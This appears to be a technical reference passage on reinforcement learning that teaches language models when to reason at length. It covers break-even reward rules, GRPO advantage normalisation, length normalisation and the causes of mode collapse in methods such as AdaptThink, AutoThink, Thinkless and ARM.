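| δ | Accuracy change (points) | Token change | Think rate, GSM8K | Think rate, MATH-500 | Think rate, AIME 2024 |
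|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −32.8% | 29.6% | 50.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | +2.8 | −36.1% | 44.4% | 33.0% | 80.2% |
| 0.02 | +2.9 | −38.6% | 24.3% | 37.4% | 78.7% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 | −53.0% | 13.1% | 23.2% | 59.6% |
| 0.075 | +1.2 | −52.4% | 28.2% | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −64.5% | 8.3% | 9.6% | 16.5% |

With $\delta=0$ the reward does not favor short responses, yet the trained model used the short mode for at least half of its responses on the two easier benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that skipping the trace may be inherently better on simple questions. That is possible, but their training also forced half of the samples into the short mode, which may have lowered the think rate where the two modes did equally well.

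A supervised baseline from the same experiments used nearly the same break-even rule without reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the model on correct short responses to questions where the short mode was at least as accurate, and on correct long responses to the rest. This was evidently not enough to teach the 1.5B model when to answer briefly. The model lost 5.1 points of accuracy, saved only 2.9% of its tokens, and even used the short mode more often on AIME (21.0%) than on GSM8K (8.8%).

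The $\delta=0$ run allows a rough check on the derivation, because it shows how well the trained model performs when the reward doesn't favour short responses. Compared with that run, scores at $\delta=0.1$ were lower by 2.1 points on GSM8K, 7.8 on MATH-500 and 8.1 on AIME, all within the formula's limit of ten points. The losses at 0.05 and 0.075 were also within their limits on every benchmark. At 0.01 and 0.02, some losses exceeded the limit by up to 2.6 points, which could easily be noise. The think rates are noisy too. On GSM8K, the rate rises from 13.1% to 28.2% between 0.05 and 0.075, where one would expect it to fall.

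The effect of $\delta$ on hard questions is clearest on AIME. At $\delta=0.1$ the model answered 83.5% of AIME in the short mode, although before training the short mode had solved only 14.0% of it and the long mode 29.4%. Accuracy ended at 26.7%, a smaller drop than so much use of the short mode would suggest. One likely reason is that many AIME problems are close to unsolvable for a 1.5B model, so answering them in the short mode loses little accuracy. Another is that the short responses had become longer. The average AIME response was 5,301 tokens, so even if every long response had reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, the short ones would have averaged more than 3,000, compared with 2,190 before training.

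### AutoThink: four reward values and three stages

AutoThink, the method of Tu and colleagues in *Learning When to Think* (2025), varies the penalty for a wrong answer as well as the reward for a correct one:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long mode | +1 | 0 |
| Short mode | +2 | −1 |

The average reward is $q_L$ in the long mode and $2q_S-(1-q_S)=3q_S-1$ in the short mode, so the short mode earns more when

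$$q_S>\frac{1+q_L}{3}$$

This rule favours the short mode on easy questions and the long mode on hard ones. If the long mode is always right, the short mode needs 67% accuracy to earn the same reward. If the long mode is always wrong, the short mode still needs 33%, and on a question that neither mode can solve, the long mode earns one point more. When the two modes are equally accurate, the short mode earns more only if that accuracy is above 50%. A model that solves a question 40% of the time in either mode would therefore learn to reason at length on it, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

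Although correct short answers earn double, Tu and colleagues found that this reward on its own quickly drove DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to the long mode. The break-even rule may help explain why. The untrained model averaged 48.6% with its usual prompt, so the short mode would need 49.5% to break even. It reached only 37.5%, so the long mode earns more reward on average.

They therefore train in three stages. Stage 1 reduces the rewards of whichever mode makes up more than half of the batch. Stage 2 uses the four values unchanged and raises the training limit from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000, so that the model can improve its answers in both modes. Stage 3 adds a term for length:

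$$r'=\begin{cases}r-1+e^{-\alpha z} & \text{correct}\\ r+1-e^{-\beta z} & \text{wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations longer the response is than the average for its question, calculated separately for correct and wrong responses. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, a correct response that is one standard deviation longer than average loses about 0.05, and a wrong one gains about 0.05. This is meant to encourage brief responses when the model is right and thorough ones when it is wrong. These amounts are small compared with the four main values.

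On the 1.5B model, stage 3 cut the average response from 7,295 tokens to 5,108 without losing accuracy. When Tu and colleagues skipped stage 2, accuracy was 47.6% instead of 51.7% at a similar response length. It seems that the reward should start to shorten responses only after the model has learned to use both modes well. On DeepScaleR-Preview, a 1.5B model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, stage 3 reduced token use by 7% and accuracy by 1.6 points.

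### When a correct long answer gets a negative advantage

The break-even points compare average rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages within a group. A correct long answer earns less than a correct short one, so it can fall below its group's average. Under the Thinkless reward with $\gamma=0.1$, a group of four long and four short rollouts, all correct, has a mean reward of 0.95, so the short rollouts get an advantage of +0.05 and the long ones −0.05.

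Part of this effect is intended. The probabilities of the two control tokens sum to 1, so making the short mode more likely on this question makes the long mode less likely. But the negative advantage applies to the whole rollout, so the update also lowers the probability of thousands of tokens of valid reasoning.

Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, works out when this happens for a reward of 1 for a short correct response, $1-\lambda$ for a long correct one and 0 for a wrong one. (This $\lambda$ is a premium, unrelated to the penalty weight in AdaptThink.) If a share $p$ of the group is correct and a share $s$ of the correct responses is short, the mean reward is $p\,[1-\lambda(1-s)]$. A long correct response falls below it when

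$$p>\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda(1-s)}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and half of the correct responses short, the threshold is two-thirds. With $\lambda=0.1$ it is about 95%, so all the responses in a group of eight must be correct to reach it. A small premium therefore limits the problem to questions where the model has little left to learn about correctness, but a large one also causes it on questions that the model still gets wrong fairly often.

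Vollmer ran into the problem while training Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model, with $\lambda=0.5$ and groups of 16. The reward depended on length rather than on a control token, and a correct response earned the full reward if it was no longer than the median correct response in its group. After 40 steps, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had risen from 35.9% to 43.9%. By step 78, when more groups had passed the two-thirds threshold, it had fallen to 34.3%. Accuracy on HMMT February 2026, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 42.4% at step 50 to 24.2%.

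Vollmer attributes the failure to negative advantages for correct responses, and the timing is consistent with this. But the average pass rate had only reached about 57%, so many groups were still below the threshold, and the reward favored shorter responses throughout the run. The remedy is to set any negative advantage for a correct response to zero. Vollmer used it for later models but never repeated the failed run with it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

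*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* addresses the same problem with Correctness-Preserving Advantage Shaping. It first calculates the ordinary GRPO advantage from rewards of 1 and 0 for correctness alone, and only then adds a bonus:

$$A_i=\begin{cases}A_i^{\text{GRPO}}+\delta & \text{correct, short mode}\\ A_i^{\text{GRPO}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

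A correct answer has a reward of 1, and the mean of rewards that are all 0 or 1 can't exceed 1, so a correct long answer never gets a negative advantage. Its advantage is positive if the group contains a wrong answer and zero if all the answers are correct. When all are correct, each short answer gets $+\delta$.

The guarantee covers the reasoning text but not the choice of mode. In the all-correct group, the short control token still gains probability and the long one loses it, which is appropriate for an easy question. But if the model has stopped sampling the long mode on some question and all eight rollouts are short and correct, ordinary group comparison would give each of them zero, while the bonus gives each $+\delta$. Training then keeps strengthening the short mode even though the group has no long response to compare it with.

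In the paper's ablation, responses grew faster at first and reached a higher peak length with the shaped advantage than without it, then shrank to a similar final length. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was also consistently higher with the shaped advantage. This would be expected if the ordinary advantage had been suppressing useful reasoning early in training.

Other methods separate brevity from correctness more completely. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calculates the length part of the advantage among correct responses only, so that wrong answers don't shift the baseline. It also makes this part stronger on questions with a higher pass rate. It reports about 60% fewer tokens on GSM8K and over 20% fewer on AIME 2025, with accuracy maintained or improved. *ADaPT* applies its mode reward only to the token that starts the thinking, so only the correctness reward affects the tokens of the trace.

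### How dividing by the standard deviation inflates a small premium

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the premium is 0.01 and a group has four short and four long rollouts, all correct. The short rollouts get a reward of 1 and the long ones 0.99, so the mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005. After the division, the short rollouts have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. A premium of 0.5 would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale of the rewards.

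When the split is uneven, the rarer mode gets the advantage of larger magnitude. If one rollout is short and seven are long, the short one gets +2.65 and the long ones get −0.38 each. If seven are short and one is long, the long one gets −2.65, the same advantage a single wrong answer gets in a group of eight when the reward depends only on correctness.

The division changes how brevity trades off against accuracy. In the earlier group, where the long mode was always right and the short mode was right half of the time, the long mode scored about 1.15 higher (+0.58 against −0.58). In the all-correct group above, the short mode scores 2 higher. A premium of 0.01 on an easy question therefore outweighs a loss of half the accuracy on another question.

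The division also lowers the accuracy at which the short mode breaks even on a single question. Suppose that the long mode always solves the question, a correct long answer earns 0.99, a wrong answer earns 0, and every group has four rollouts in each mode. The short mode then needs 99% accuracy to break even without the division, but only about 75% with it. If the short mode is right 80% of the time, all four short rollouts are correct in 41% of groups, and these groups each favour the short mode by 2. The other groups favour the long mode, but only by about 0.9 on average. A trainer who chose a premium of 0.01 to be cautious would therefore accept a loss of up to about 25 percentage points of accuracy on such a question.

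Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet call this the normalization-amplification problem in their three-mode paper, *Learning When to Think*. They point out that it diverts training from solving harder problems to shortening answers that are already correct. Like Fang and colleagues, they subtract the mean without dividing. Correctness-Preserving Advantage Shaping keeps the division but adds its bonus afterwards, so the bonus stays at $\delta$.

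Dividing by the standard deviation does much less harm when rewards can only be 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) notes that in a group of eight with mixed results, the standard deviation lies between 0.331 and 0.5, so the scale varies by a factor of 1.51 at most. The models in that paper learn to recommend items from fractional rewards based on the votes of up to 40 people, and after the division a single vote can count as much as all 40. One training run on a 3-billion-parameter model diverged under this scaling. But a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally once the method also controlled length, and the scaling even helped.

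*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) similarly finds that removing the division improved results where rewards were continuous and noisy, but made little difference where they were sparse and noise-free. A premium for short answers brings sparse, noise-free rewards closer to the continuous, noisy kind, because it adds small differences to groups that otherwise had none.

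The premium can also affect which groups are discarded as uninformative. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two variants. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and DAPO drops groups whose standard deviation is zero. If DAPO's filter uses only correctness, it removes every all-correct group, but if it uses rewards that include the premium, it keeps all-correct groups that contain both modes.

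## Why training collapses into one mode

Mode collapse happens when training pushes a model with two modes towards using one of them for nearly all questions, whatever their difficulty. If the reward favours the better mode on each question, training should raise the think rate on hard questions and lower it on easy ones, but it often moves the rate in the same direction on both. Some runs have collapsed into the short mode and others into the long one, in one case within about ten steps. Researchers disagree about the cause.

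### What counts as collapse

Mode collapse can also mean a general loss of variety in what a model produces. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a case of this, which it calls diversity collapse. A model learned through reinforcement learning to propose research ideas, which a program carried out and scored. On one task, improving the training of a small language model, it converged on two proposals: replacing one kind of normalisation layer with another, and averaging the small model's weights over successive checkpoints. Collapse in the choice of mode is much narrower. A model can open every response with the short control token and still write varied solutions, or it can keep both modes while all its long traces follow the same plan.

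Heavy use of one mode can also be the right choice. After training with AdaptThink, Zhang and colleagues' 7B model answered 99.6% of GSM8K problems in the short mode, which would look like collapse if GSM8K were the only test. On AIME 2024, the same model used the short mode for 6.3% of responses. Before training, its short mode trailed its long mode in accuracy by less than three points on GSM8K and by 29 points on AIME, so both rates are roughly what training should produce if it tolerates a five-point loss in accuracy.

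Let $\Delta$ be the average reward of the short mode on a question minus that of the long mode. Preferring the short mode is justified where $\Delta$ is positive. In a collapse, the model uses the short mode even on questions where $\Delta$ is clearly negative, or the long mode even where it is clearly positive. Researchers can't detect this from the think rate alone and have to force both modes on the same questions and compare the rewards.

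### The Thinkless run

Fang and colleagues first tried ordinary GRPO on their warm-up model. Each step used 128 questions with eight rollouts each. Within 120 steps, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 rollouts per step were long, and the model chose the short mode regardless of a question's difficulty. At least 119 of the 128 groups in a step then contained no long rollouts, so the batch could provide almost no evidence in favor of the long mode.

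Fang and colleagues blame length normalisation, which gives a control token followed by $T$ other tokens a weight of $1/(T+1)$. On MATH-500, the warm-up model averages 989 tokens in the short mode and 6,209 in the long mode, so the weights are about 1/990 and 1/6,210. They argue that the long control token is therefore updated too slowly, short rollouts dominate the updates, and the policy collapses into one mode.

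The weights differ by a factor of six, but the larger weight on short rollouts amplifies negative advantages as well as positive ones. A short rollout with a negative advantage therefore pushes the model away from the short mode more strongly, so it isn't obvious that the imbalance favours short responses.

### A calculation for a single question

The following calculation is original to this reference. It considers a single question, omits clipping and the KL penalty, and uses mean-centred advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, as Thinkless does. Let $p$ be the probability of the short mode. The model gives each control token a score, called a logit. The logit gap, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is the short token's logit minus the long token's. Raising $z$ makes the short mode more likely.

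A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of the short control token by $1-p$ per unit and lowers that of the long one by $p$. The average reward over both modes is the baseline, so short rollouts have an average advantage of $(1-p)\Delta$ and long ones $-p\Delta$. Short rollouts occur with probability $p$ and long ones with probability $1-p$. Suppose for now that within each mode, length has nothing to do with reward. Multiplying frequency, advantage, slope and weight for each mode, and adding the two, gives the average push on the logit gap:

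$$\text{push}\ \propto\ p(1-p)\,\Delta\left[\frac{1-p}{T_S+1}+\frac{p}{T_L+1}\right]$$

Everything except $\Delta$ is positive. The direction of the push therefore depends only on which mode earns more, and length normalisation changes its speed.

In the group of eight from the introduction to GRPO, all four long rollouts are correct, but only two of the four short ones are. The mean-centred advantages sum to −1 for the short rollouts and +1 for the long ones, so both sets push the policy towards long responses. The short rollouts supply 86% of that push because length normalisation gives them more weight. In this group, length normalisation therefore speeds up the move away from the short mode.

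The speed does depend on where the policy stands. With lengths of 989 and 6,209 tokens, the bracket is about 0.00097 at $p=0.05$ and 0.00020 at $p=0.95$, while $p(1-p)$ is the same at both. For the same difference in reward, a policy that is nearly all short therefore leaves that state almost five times more slowly than a policy that is nearly all long leaves its own. If every control token had the same weight, the two speeds would be equal. (The bracket uses average lengths. Strictly it needs the average of $1/(T+1)$, which is somewhat larger when lengths vary.)

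Sampling makes a lopsided policy even harder to correct. If one mode has a probability of 2%, a group of eight responses contains no example of it 85% of the time ($0.98^8\approx0.85$), so most groups provide no comparison between the modes. The rest usually contain a single example, whose result may be luck. *AdaThinking-E* illustrates this with a group of 16 in which 13 of 15 long responses are correct and the only short one is also correct. The long mode's accuracy is 87% and the short mode's is 100%, so a naive comparison would steer the model away from the long mode even though it was working well.

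### How length can change the direction after all

The calculation does not explain why ordinary GRPO drifted towards short responses. When Fang and colleagues gave the control token a weight that did not depend on length, the think rate rose at first, which they put down to the higher accuracy of long responses. If the reward was the same in both runs, as their comparison implies, $\Delta$ must have favoured the long mode on average at the start. Ordinary GRPO should then have drifted towards long responses too, perhaps at a different speed.

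Two of the simplifying assumptions could be responsible. One is that length has nothing to do with reward. In the three-mode *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet note that wrong answers tend to be markedly longer than correct ones. Suppose that all eight rollouts in a group are short, six of them correct at 800 tokens and two wrong at 1,600. With Thinkless's rewards of 1 and −1, the correct ones have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −1.5, which sum to zero over the group. But after the division by length, the control token receives

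$$\frac{6\times0.5}{801}-\frac{2\times1.5}{1601}\approx 0.0037-0.0019=+0.0019$$

so the push towards the short mode is positive although the group contains no long response to beat. With equal weights the sum would be exactly zero.

A group of eight long rollouts gets a push towards the long mode for the same reason. It is much weaker, because $1/(T+1)$ varies less among long responses. Allowing for the link between length and reward adds a term to the formula:

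$$\text{push}\ \propto\ p(1-p)\left\{\Delta\left[\frac{1-p}{T_S+1}+\frac{p}{T_L+1}\right]+C_S-C_L\right\}$$

where $C_S$ and $C_L$ are the covariances between the reward and $1/(T+1)$ within each mode. (A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.) If long responses are also correct three-quarters of the time, at 5,000 tokens when correct and 10,000 when wrong, $C_S-C_L$ is about 0.0002. The long mode then has to earn about 0.3 more than the short mode just to hold its share at an even split, and about 0.9 more once the short mode has 95% of the responses. These lengths are invented, and wrong answers to the same question may not be twice as long as correct ones. A smaller gap would still push in the same direction.

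The other assumption is that each question has its own $p$. Early in training, though, a model probably has a general leaning towards one mode, and every question in the batch affects it. Easy questions have shorter responses in both modes, so length normalisation gives them more influence. We can estimate how much this could matter from the warm-up model's accuracies and response lengths on GSM8K and AIME, assuming $\gamma=0.5$ (the Thinkless default) and a policy split evenly between the modes.

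| | Easy question (GSM8K) | Hard question (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short and long | 82.0%, 82.5% | 8.0%, 30.7% |
| Tokens, short and long | 441, 2,363 | 3,977, 18,685 |
| Δ | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| Bracket at p = 0.5 | 0.00134 | 0.00015 |

In a batch with one easy question for every two hard ones, the average $\Delta$ is −0.07, so weighting all questions equally would move the shared leaning towards the long mode. But under length normalisation, each easy question counts nearly nine times as much as a hard one, which makes the pull towards the short mode about six times as strong as the pull towards the long mode.

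Fang and colleagues may be right that length normalisation caused their collapse. They attribute it to slow updates on the control token for long responses, but slow updates alone don't push the model toward either mode. That also requires a link between length and reward, either among responses to the same question or between easy and hard questions. Both links are likely in mathematics, but nobody appears to have measured how large they were in the Thinkless run.

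An ablation in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* gives more direct evidence. The method weights each response by its length to the power $-\beta$, so $\beta=1$ resembles ordinary GRPO and $\beta=0$ weights all responses equally. Values nearer 1 produced more short-mode responses, and values nearer 0 produced more long ones. The exponent also changes how strongly the other tokens in each response are trained, so the effect may not come only through the control token. The paper also attributes collapse to the negative advantages that a short premium can give correct long answers. For the control token, $\Delta$ already includes the effect of these negative advantages. They would add to a collapse by degrading the long traces, which lowers the long mode's later reward.

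Fang and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so none of these figures gives an absolute speed of learning. The effect of a push of 0.0002 depends on its size relative to the gradients from thousands of response tokens, which act on the same parameters.

### Collapse into the long mode

Length normalisation does not always favour short responses. *ARM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used it and reported the opposite of Thinkless's collapse towards short responses. The models in *ARM* choose among four formats: a direct answer, a short chain of reasoning, code, and a long chain of reasoning. Wu, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 10,800 questions, each with a solution in every format, and then trained them with standard GRPO on commonsense and mathematics questions.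 As in Thinkless, the objective divided each response's loss by its length. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no extra reward for short answers.

The models converged on the long format within about ten steps. Wu and colleagues call this format collapse and attribute it to GRPO, which optimises only for correct answers and so keeps reinforcing whichever format is right most often. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned models spread their responses fairly evenly over the formats, with direct answers the most common and long reasoning the least. On the mathematical and symbolic tasks, direct answers from the 7B model were right only 35.2% of the time.

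The two formats also differed extremely in length. When Wu and colleagues later forced their finished 7B model into each format, direct answers averaged 13 tokens and long ones about 1,050. If those lengths are typical of early training, the control token in a direct answer had about 75 times the weight of the one in a long answer. The single-question formula predicts that this would hurt direct answers, because each wrong one sharply lowers the probability of choosing that format. This may partly explain why the collapse took ten steps when the Thinkless run took about a hundred, although the models, data and training settings all differed.

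This collapse was wasteful on easy questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the finished model scored 84.1% when it answered directly in 10 tokens and 84.0% when it reasoned for 259 tokens. A reward for correctness is about the same in both cases, so these questions did nothing to counter the preference for long reasoning that the model had learned on mathematics.

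Training for accuracy can lengthen a model's reasoning even when the model has no mode to choose. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO in the short mode alone, rewarding only correct answers. The 8B model's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200.

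To see where the growth came from, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training questions from the original 8B model. They scored how closely each response resembled the model's own long-mode text by comparing the probability the model gives to the same words after a long-mode prompt and after a short-mode one. Correct responses resembled long-mode text slightly more than wrong responses to the same question did, by 3 percentile points when averaged over questions. A single gradient step on the advantages for these responses shifted the model's internal activations towards their long-mode pattern. When they shuffled the advantages among responses to the same question, the shift was smaller and in the opposite direction.

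A gap of 3 percentile points is small, and one gradient step gives only limited evidence of what training does over many steps. Still, the result suggests that a reward for correctness pushes a model towards long reasoning on hard mathematics even without a control token. Zhu and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens instead of dividing by each response's length, so length normalisation like that in Thinkless did not contribute to the gap.

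A premium for short answers does not always reverse the pull: with AutoThink's reward alone, the 1.5B model still went to the long mode.

By the same account, training should collapse into the short mode where long reasoning is less useful. *AdaThinking-E* trains a model to answer questions about documents, many of which need only a fact from the page, such as the department that issued a memo. After a warm-up in both modes, plain GRPO quickly led the model to skip reasoning on every question. The paper attributes this to a length bias, in which a reward spread evenly over a response gives each token more when the response is short. It says DAPO's correction for this bias is not enough because DAPO treats the control token like any other. This explanation has the same gap as the one for Thinkless, since a penalty spread over fewer tokens is also larger per token. The paper also observes that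 reasoning can lower accuracy on document benchmarks, so the short mode may have earned more reward on most of the training questions.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a similar case, in which a model that generates research ideas had no control token. Over the first 20 rounds of training, ideas that followed the longest 30% of reasoning traces ran successfully less often than ideas that followed the shortest 30%, and the model's traces became shorter. The paper suggests that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were harder to carry out.

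### When one mode is missing from the start

The distilled DeepSeek models start with almost no chance of producing a short response, so ordinary GRPO samples only long ones and can learn only from them.

Zhang and colleagues ran this as a comparison for AdaptThink. The average response on MATH-500 fell to around 3,500 tokens because the model learned to avoid responses that exceeded the training limit, then grew again. The short mode never appeared, although their pilot study had shown that it was good enough for many of the questions.

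Strictly speaking, this isn't a collapse, since the policy starts with one mode and stays there. The formula also describes this case, because when $p$ is near zero, the factor $p(1-p)$ makes the push tiny however large $\Delta$ is. It predicts that the policy will keep its starting mode, which is the long mode for a distilled reasoning model and presumably the short one for an ordinary instruction-following model. Starting with only one mode can't explain the Thinkless run or the ARM run, because both warm-ups had taught the models to produce every mode.

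### Small advantages that grow

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet offer a more general explanation, in which the mode is a single choice that reinforces itself. The model samples a mode with slightly higher reward more often, so that mode receives more reinforcement and soon replaces the others. They describe using only one mode as stable and any mixed split as unstable. They expect the effect to be stronger in small distilled models because their outputs vary little and they strongly tend to reason at length.

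In an early two-mode trial on number puzzles, where extra reasoning barely improved accuracy, the model collapsed into the long mode when the reward included no premium for the short mode, and into the short mode when that premium was too large.

The formula supports part of this. The factor $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.09 at $p=0.1$ to 0.25 at $p=0.5$, so a rare mode's share grows faster as the mode becomes more common. But with a fixed $\Delta$, only one of the two extremes is stable, and the policy leaves the other very slowly. If the favoured mode does get more reward on the question, the growth of its share is ordinary learning. A small reward difference leads to collapse only if something else extends the preference to questions where the other mode is better, or makes the difference itself grow.

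Shared parameters can do the first of these, as the example of the easy and hard questions showed, and practice can do the second. Each rollout trains the text of its own mode as well as the control token, so the mode with more samples improves faster, and $\Delta$ moves further in its favour. Fang and colleagues describe a version of this in which some questions have low accuracy in the short mode at first, and a model that changes its choice too quickly sends them to the long mode before training can improve its short answers. This feedback could make both extremes stable, so a run would end in whichever mode got ahead early.

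Mean-centring can cancel a reward bonus meant to correct the collapse. If every rollout in a group is correct and uses the same mode, any constant bonus for that mode is the same for all of them, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Kassenaar and colleagues point out that a collapsing policy produces exactly these uniform groups, so the bonus loses its effect when it is most needed.

### What bandit theory adds

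For a single question, choosing a control token is a small bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. The model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and theorists have studied policy gradients for this kind of choice in detail.

Results on permanent collapse are fairly reassuring for the plain gradient bandit algorithm. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the algorithm eventually finds the best arm at any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same average reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports no theoretical result showing that the algorithm settles on an inferior arm, although the choice of baseline visibly changed how fast it learned.

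More aggressive updates are riskier. *Small steps no more* describes how some accelerated versions of the policy gradient work well with exact gradients but, when they learn from samples, can commit to an inferior arm before exploring the others enough. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures this tendency with a committal rate, which is how quickly an arm's probability approaches 1 if sampling returns that arm every time. If the rate is $\alpha$, the total probability of the other arms shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$ after $t$ steps. Reliable convergence to the best arm requires a low rate for the inferior ones. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of 1.

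When every response in a group uses the same mode, equal weights and mean-centred advantages give the control token no net push, so the model doesn't become more likely to choose a mode just because it has sampled it many times in a row. Length normalisation removes this protection if correct answers are shorter. A bonus for short answers also removes it if the trainer adds the bonus after subtracting the mean.

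Training with three or more modes can get stuck in a way that training with two cannot. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) analyses policies that are close to a corner, meaning that nearly all the probability is on one arm. If that arm is not the best one, its logit can still grow faster than the best arm's, because each logit's update is proportional to the arm's current probability. A test problem in *Beyond variance reduction* shows how large this effect can be even before the policy reaches a corner. Three arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts with about 49% on each of the two inferior arms and just over 2% on the best. The average reward is then about 0.37, so the middle arm is well above average, and its logit grows roughly ten times as fast as the best arm's.

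This can't happen with only two arms, because the worse arm is always below the average. It could happen in a model with modes for no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning. If, on a hard question, no reasoning nearly always fails, brief reasoning sometimes works and long reasoning works better, the model could settle on brief reasoning for a long time before shifting to long reasoning.

These theorems assume that every question has its own set of logits. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* also proposes a gradient that avoids the trap, but it gives a counterexample in which the gradient's guarantee fails once different situations share parameters, and language models share nearly all of their parameters. The theory also guarantees only that the policy will recover eventually, which is of little use to a trainer who stops after 600 steps.

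### Telling the causes apart

Several of these explanations may apply to the same training run, but they predict different results when a trainer changes one setting at a time.

| Cause | Predicted direction | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | Short, if correct answers are shorter or easy questions outweigh hard ones | Keep the reward and the starting model, and give every control token the same weight |
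| Higher average reward | The mode that earns more over the training questions: often long for correctness alone, short with a large enough premium | Change only the premium |
| No samples of one mode | The mode in which the model starts | Force some rollouts into the missing mode |
| Self-reinforcement | The mode that gets ahead first | Repeat the run from several starting splits and random seeds |

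Average reward is the general explanation that best fits the published runs. It accounts for ARM's collapse into long reasoning, the failure of AutoThink's reward when used alone, and the way the number-puzzle trial changed direction with the premium. Thinkless is the main exception. Its two runs apparently differed only in how the objective weighted the control token, yet they began moving in opposite directions. That is hard to explain without length normalisation, but Fang and colleagues show only one training curve for each method, and a process that amplifies small early differences could make two runs diverge by chance.

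The most useful missing measurement is the reward of each mode during a collapse. A trainer could pause training every ten steps, force both modes on a fixed set of easy and hard questions, and record $\Delta$ and the lengths of correct and wrong responses. If the policy keeps moving towards the short mode while the average $\Delta$ is negative, average reward can't be the cause, and the lengths would show whether normalisation is strong enough to explain the movement. If $\Delta$ starts near zero and grows in favour of whichever mode is used more, and that mode varies from seed to seed, the collapse is reinforcing itself because the more common mode gets more practice.

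## Changing how strongly the control token is updated

Length normalisation gives the control token much less weight in a long response than in a short one, which may be why ordinary GRPO collapsed in the Thinkless run. The most direct remedy is to set the weight by hand. Other methods give the control token its own reward, or train only that token.

### The decoupled objective in Thinkless

Fang and colleagues call their remedy Decoupled GRPO, or DeGRPO. Let $\mathcal{L}_{i,t}$ be the clipped GRPO term for token $t$ of rollout $i$, with the control token at $t=0$ and $T_i$ further tokens after it. The objective is

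$$J_{\text{DeGRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{i,0}+\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathcal{L}_{i,t}-\beta D_i\right)\right]$$

The first term trains the choice of mode. Ordinary GRPO would multiply it by $1/(T_i+1)$, whereas DeGRPO multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$ regardless of response length. The second term trains the text and averages over only the response tokens, which changes almost nothing because $1/T_i$ and $1/(T_i+1)$ are nearly equal. The third term is the usual KL penalty. DeGRPO weights the first two terms separately but uses the same advantage for both, so if a correct long answer's reward is below its group's average, the update still lowers the probability of its reasoning.

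Fang and colleagues set $\alpha=0.001$. Under ordinary GRPO, the control token of a 1,000-token answer already has that weight, so the change mainly affects long rollouts. The table shows the weight under each rule for the warm-up model's average response lengths.

| Response | Tokens | Weight under GRPO | Change with α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, short | 441 | 0.00226 | × 0.44 |
| GSM8K, long | 2,363 | 0.00042 | × 2.4 |
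| MATH-500, short | 989 | 0.00101 | × 0.99 |
| MATH-500, long | 6,209 | 0.00016 | × 6.2 |
| AIME 2024, short | 3,977 | 0.00025 | × 4.0 |
| AIME 2024, long | 18,685 | 0.00005 | × 18.7 |

DeGRPO therefore shifts influence from short responses to long ones and from easy questions to hard ones. The covariance terms disappear from the single-question formula for the push on the logit gap, leaving $\alpha\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$. Only the difference in reward, $\Delta$, now determines the direction of the push, and the policy leaves either extreme at the same speed.

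Fang and colleagues also want to correct a second imbalance, between one control token and the thousands of response tokens that follow it. A value of 0.001 does little about this. The weights of the response tokens add up to 1, so the control token has about 0.1% of the rollout's total. (Its real influence is probably larger. A model is nearly certain of most tokens it writes, and such tokens produce almost no gradient, while early in training it is unsure of the control token.)

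### Short answers decline, then grow

With DeGRPO, the model shifted towards long responses early in the 600 training steps, then back towards short ones. According to Fang and colleagues, the share of short answers recovered as they became more accurate, partly because training improved them and partly because the model kept the short mode for easier questions.

The accuracy of long responses declined in the second half of training. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the long mode being left with harder questions, which is plausible. Suppose the long mode solves 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. It scores 72.5% on an even mixture, but only 50% once the easy questions have moved to the short mode, even though its ability has not changed. Forcing the model to use the long mode on a fixed set of questions throughout training would show whether this shift explains the whole decline.

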